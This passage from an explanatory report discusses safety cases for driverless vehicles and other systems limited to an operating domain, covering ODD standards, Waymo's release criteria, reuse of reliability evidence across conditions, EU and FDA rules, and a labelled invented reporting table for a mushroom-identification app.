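Engineers combine these kinds of evidence in a safety case. *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* (Ryan and McDermid, 2024) gives a typical definition of a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a specific environment. The argument explains why the evidence supports that claim, for example why tests at one bus station are evidence about another.

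The three things that Hawkins asks developers of restricted vehicles to show can each become a branch of the case. For a driverless shuttle that should run only on dry roads, they might look like this:

| Claim | Possible evidence | A gap that would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| It drives safely on dry roads | Crash rate against human drivers on the same roads | Most of the miles were on quiet roads |
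| It detects when the road is no longer dry | Missed detections in trials with rain, melting snow and burst pipes | Every trial used rain |
| It then reaches a safe state | Stops from different speeds, lanes and positions | Each trial had only one shuttle |

ISO 34503 gives developers a common format for describing an operational design domain (ODD), with shared categories that include scenery, weather and other road users. A well-written ODD makes it easier to see which conditions a test left out, but it does not show that a vehicle performs well within the ODD.

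ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design is not good enough, such as a camera that can't see through glare. According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), the standard sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, and aims to make the unknown hazardous group as small as possible. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) explains that developers must evaluate the risk of known scenarios explicitly and use statistical testing to show that the risk from unknown ones is low enough. The standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk. Statistical testing covers unknown scenarios only if the test drives could have encountered them, so it bounds the risk only for the roads and seasons sampled.

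UL 4600 sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product should cover and gives reviewers a structure for checking its evidence, but it does not set a maximum crash rate. A company could therefore follow all three standards and still have to decide for itself how many kinds of flood are enough, and justify that number.

### Predicting safety before launch and checking it afterwards

Waymo's process shows how a company can organise this evidence. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle et al., 2025) describes how Waymo predicts a new release's safety from simulation, closed-course tests and driving on public roads, then uses results from the road to confirm the prediction for a specific ODD. The paper lists 12 criteria for approving a release. One compares predicted collision rates with those of human drivers, using actual and simulated collisions and near misses.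 Another covers scenarios with a high potential for injury, including how quickly Waymo is still discovering new ones. If that rate remains high, Waymo probably has many more to find.

The "impeded progress" criterion covers improper stops and stranded vehicles, so it tests part of the fallback. None of the 12 criteria is mainly about detecting the edge of the operational design domain (ODD), although the more general criteria on hazards and requirements could include it. A separate criterion would make it easier to see whether the system had passed a test of that detection.

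Approval also involves deciding how to launch. Waymo can add conditions such as denser fog one at a time, release software to part of the fleet first, and cap the number of miles, with lower caps in some cities than others. Favarò and colleagues give the example of two cities where rainfall stays within the same permitted range but is heavier in one than the other, so the same operational design domain can carry different risks in different places.

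The paper is the company's own account and gives no numerical targets, so outsiders can't tell how strict the criteria are or how accurate the predictions have been. A prediction published before launch, with a range of uncertainty, would be much stronger evidence, because outsiders could see if it was wrong. The process includes measures for handling failures that appear after launch, such as suspending some or all of the service. Waymo used such measures after its cars drove into floodwater in 2026.

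### When the boundary itself is uncertain

A safety case for a restricted system depends on someone knowing where the domain ends. Ryan and McDermid argue that the domain people write down differs from the one in which a neural network works, because people describe roads and weather but the network receives arrays of numbers. In their example, an image recogniser labelled street art on a building as a bus, though the painting would be unlikely to confuse a human driver. Fog may not be as hard for the network as it is for people. They warn that relying on the human description will give developers false confidence, and suggest probing the network to find out where it fails, though they are not sure how feasible this is.

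Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, tried to draw such boundaries for a car that parks itself. They began with conventional limits, such as classifying rain above 0.77 cm an hour as heavy. They then fitted a decision tree, a set of yes-or-no rules, to simulated drives to find which combinations of light, fog, rain and speed belonged in the domain. Some of the resulting rules are implausible because they imply that driving faster can bring a car back into its safe domain. In one range of conditions, a rule excludes speeds above 43.79 km/h, but another admits speeds above 56.64 km/h if the rain is not too heavy. The rules probably reflect the particular drives in the simulation, and their two decimal places imply more certainty than the data can support.

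Even a correct boundary is hard to enforce with imperfect sensors. Suppose a vehicle is safe only when visibility is at least 200 metres, and its visibility sensor can read up to 15% too high. The gate has to refuse at any reading below 230 metres, so it will also refuse some safe conditions.

The boundary can also move during a journey. In *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring*, Nolte, Jatzkowski and colleagues (2020) propose that a vehicle monitor its own condition and restrict its domain when something breaks. A car with a failed headlight might still be safe by day but not at night. They would have the vehicle adapt its driving to its remaining abilities, but also suggest a separate fallback for serious faults, because planning a new manoeuvre can take seconds.

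Hawkins notes that no published list of ODD conditions is guaranteed to be complete and recommends revising the ODD as experience accumulates. But each revision changes what the earlier evidence covers. If a developer adds "no standing water" to an ODD after a flood, the earlier mileage still shows how the car drove on dry roads, but provides almost no evidence that it will stay within the new limit.

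### Carrying a record to a new pattern of use

Littlewood and Strigini wrote in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that software's reliability is specific to its environment, and that test results from one environment cannot be used to predict its reliability in another. The same operating system, for example, could be much more reliable at one site than at another.

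They also explain why engineers can't easily infer from a test under harsh conditions that software will work in milder ones, as they can with bridges. A bridge that holds 40 tonnes will normally hold 30. But software can fail on a specific combination of ordinary events, and there may be no way to rank its environments by how stressful they are. For example, an image recogniser that passes a test in thick fog may still fail in thin fog.

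Later researchers found ways to apply part of a record to new conditions. *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) adjusts the upper limit on a program's failure rate according to how much more or less often each part of the code will run. In some cases, Bishop can derive a limit that holds for any change in use. This works for programs that run different code for different tasks. An image network usually performs the same sequence of calculations on every picture, so how often each part of its code runs would not change between sunshine and snow.

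*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) deals with a car that has a clean record in winter and will now drive in the same city in summer. Its Bayesian method starts with beliefs about the failure rate and updates them with evidence. After a record with no failures, the result depends heavily on those starting beliefs. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) also stresses this danger. The assessor therefore states only a few beliefs, and the method reports the lowest confidence that any starting distribution consistent with them would give.

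In their example, the assessor is 80% confident that the car fails in fewer than one in 10,000 scenarios in each season, and 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. The claim is that the car fails in at most one in 1,000 summer scenarios. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the confidence in this claim is at least 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to 89.9%, about as much as another 120 failure-free summer ones would. Further winter scenarios add less and less confidence, and no number of them can raise it beyond a limit set by the starting beliefs and the claim.

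The exchange rate of 1,000 for 120 depends on the assessor's 90%, so it doesn't apply generally. The example supports that figure with a count of difficult scenarios, which make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, but the count includes only the difficulties that somebody listed. The method also requires a reason to think the new conditions are no worse, so it gives little help to a company that has a clean record in Phoenix and wants to launch in a snowy city.

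### What the law asks

Under the EU's AI Act, many duties of a system's provider, usually the company that develops it, depend on the system's intended purpose. The Act defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends, including the specific context and conditions, as stated in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. Providers of high-risk systems must also evaluate the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use outside the intended purpose that could result from predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. If such a provider could reasonably foresee that people would use its system in fog, it would still have to evaluate that risk even if the instructions said "not for use in fog".

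The instructions for a high-risk system must state the accuracy the provider tested and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. The Act does not specify how many kinds of circumstance a provider has to test. The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet, and most will not apply directly to road vehicles, which have their own EU safety rules.

The US FDA authorises a medical device for stated indications for use, which describe the disease or condition and the patients it is for. The maker's evidence has to support those indications, and the maker can't promote the device for a new use without further authorisation. But doctors may generally use the device outside its indications.

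The FDA also has testing rules for the category of retinal software it created when it authorised IDx-DR. Developers must justify treating several samples from one patient as independent, and must measure how much results vary with the user and the camera. The logic is the same as for counting kinds of condition, since 1,000 photographs taken by one nurse with one camera are weak evidence about other nurses and cameras.

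Many new devices reach the US market through a finding of "substantial equivalence" to an existing one. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues describe this as one version of a common principle that a changed system should be no worse than the old one. They point out that such frameworks do not specify how much weight to give the earlier judgement when new evidence arrives. In practice, people often either reuse all the old evidence or discard it.

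### Whether each new domain needs its own case

Supporters of staged expansion argue that companies cannot find every hazard before launch, so they should start small, monitor closely and widen the domain as evidence accumulates. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that finding enough hazards in advance may cost too much if there are many and each is very rare. It treats both development testing and on-road monitoring as essential. Salako and Muhammad describe confidence bootstrapping, which limits early exposure and allows more as safe operation accumulates.

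A formula from Littlewood and Strigini shows how slowly this works if a developer has no other evidence. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of another t hours without one is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

A car that has run 10,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of running another 10,000 without one. If the operator wants a 95% chance that the next stage of operation will be free of failures, that stage can last only 526 hours. Each stage can be about 5% longer than the one before, so it takes 14 stages to double the total failure-free hours. Fixing faults has diminishing returns, because the faults that cause failures most often tend to appear first. In data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed from one system, increasing the average time between failures by a factor of 3.7 took nearly 12 times as much total testing.

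A car's record in one domain can help predict its performance in another. Waymo's record in other cities, for example, predicted its early rate of injury crashes in Atlanta quite well. People who want a separate safety case for each domain would object that the count of clean hours should restart when the car enters a new one. If nobody can predict reliability from one environment to another, 10,000 clean hours in a dry city don't count toward the total for a wet one. The usual definition of a safety case also supports this view, since it refers to a specific application in a specific environment. But taken literally, this view would require a new case for every street and season, and would discard useful information.

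The disagreement is partly about whether successful launches in several domains are evidence about the next one. Littlewood and Strigini consider a similar question about development methods. If a method has succeeded on all n projects and an observer starts with no opinion about it, the estimated chance that it will succeed on the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2). By this formula, five successful city launches would give the sixth an 86% chance of success. That isn't enough for a system whose failures can kill people, and it assumes that the sixth city resembles the first five. A launch that goes well in ordinary traffic can still go badly in a flood, as Waymo's did in Atlanta.

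A reasonable compromise is to give an old record more weight as evidence about ordinary driving than about the gate and the fallback. Cars meet traffic lights, cyclists and parked vans in every city, so much of the driving in a new city repeats what they have already done. The gate and the fallback matter most in the conditions that differ, such as floods, snow or a local power cut, and a clean record elsewhere may include no examples of these. Expanding in stages can then add evidence to the case for the new domain, if the developer decides before each stage which results would stop the expansion.

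### What a report should state

A reader can judge claims about a system that can refuse to answer only if its developer reports several figures separately, with the number of cases behind each. The developer should also identify the software version, describe the test conditions, and say which kinds of condition it kept out of development. The table gives invented results for an app that identifies wild mushrooms. Its developer tested 10,000 ordinary photos and 1,000 of each of 12 new kinds, such as photos of dried mushrooms or photos taken with a flash.

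| What to report | Example | What it helps to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Answered 8,100 of 10,000 ordinary photographs and 2,400 of 12,000 new ones | How much the system does in each setting |
| Error on accepted inputs | Wrong on 162 of the 8,100 (2%) and 600 of the 2,400 (25%) | Claims A and B |
| Misses by kind of condition | Refused at least 95% of the photographs it would have got wrong in 9 kinds out of 12, but not with dried mushrooms, very young ones or flash | Claim C |
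| Fate of refused cases | Of 1,900 ordinary photographs refused, an expert identified 1,500 within a day, and 400 users got no answer | The fallback |
| Performance without the gate | Would have been right on 1,300 of those 1,900 | Claim D and over-refusal |
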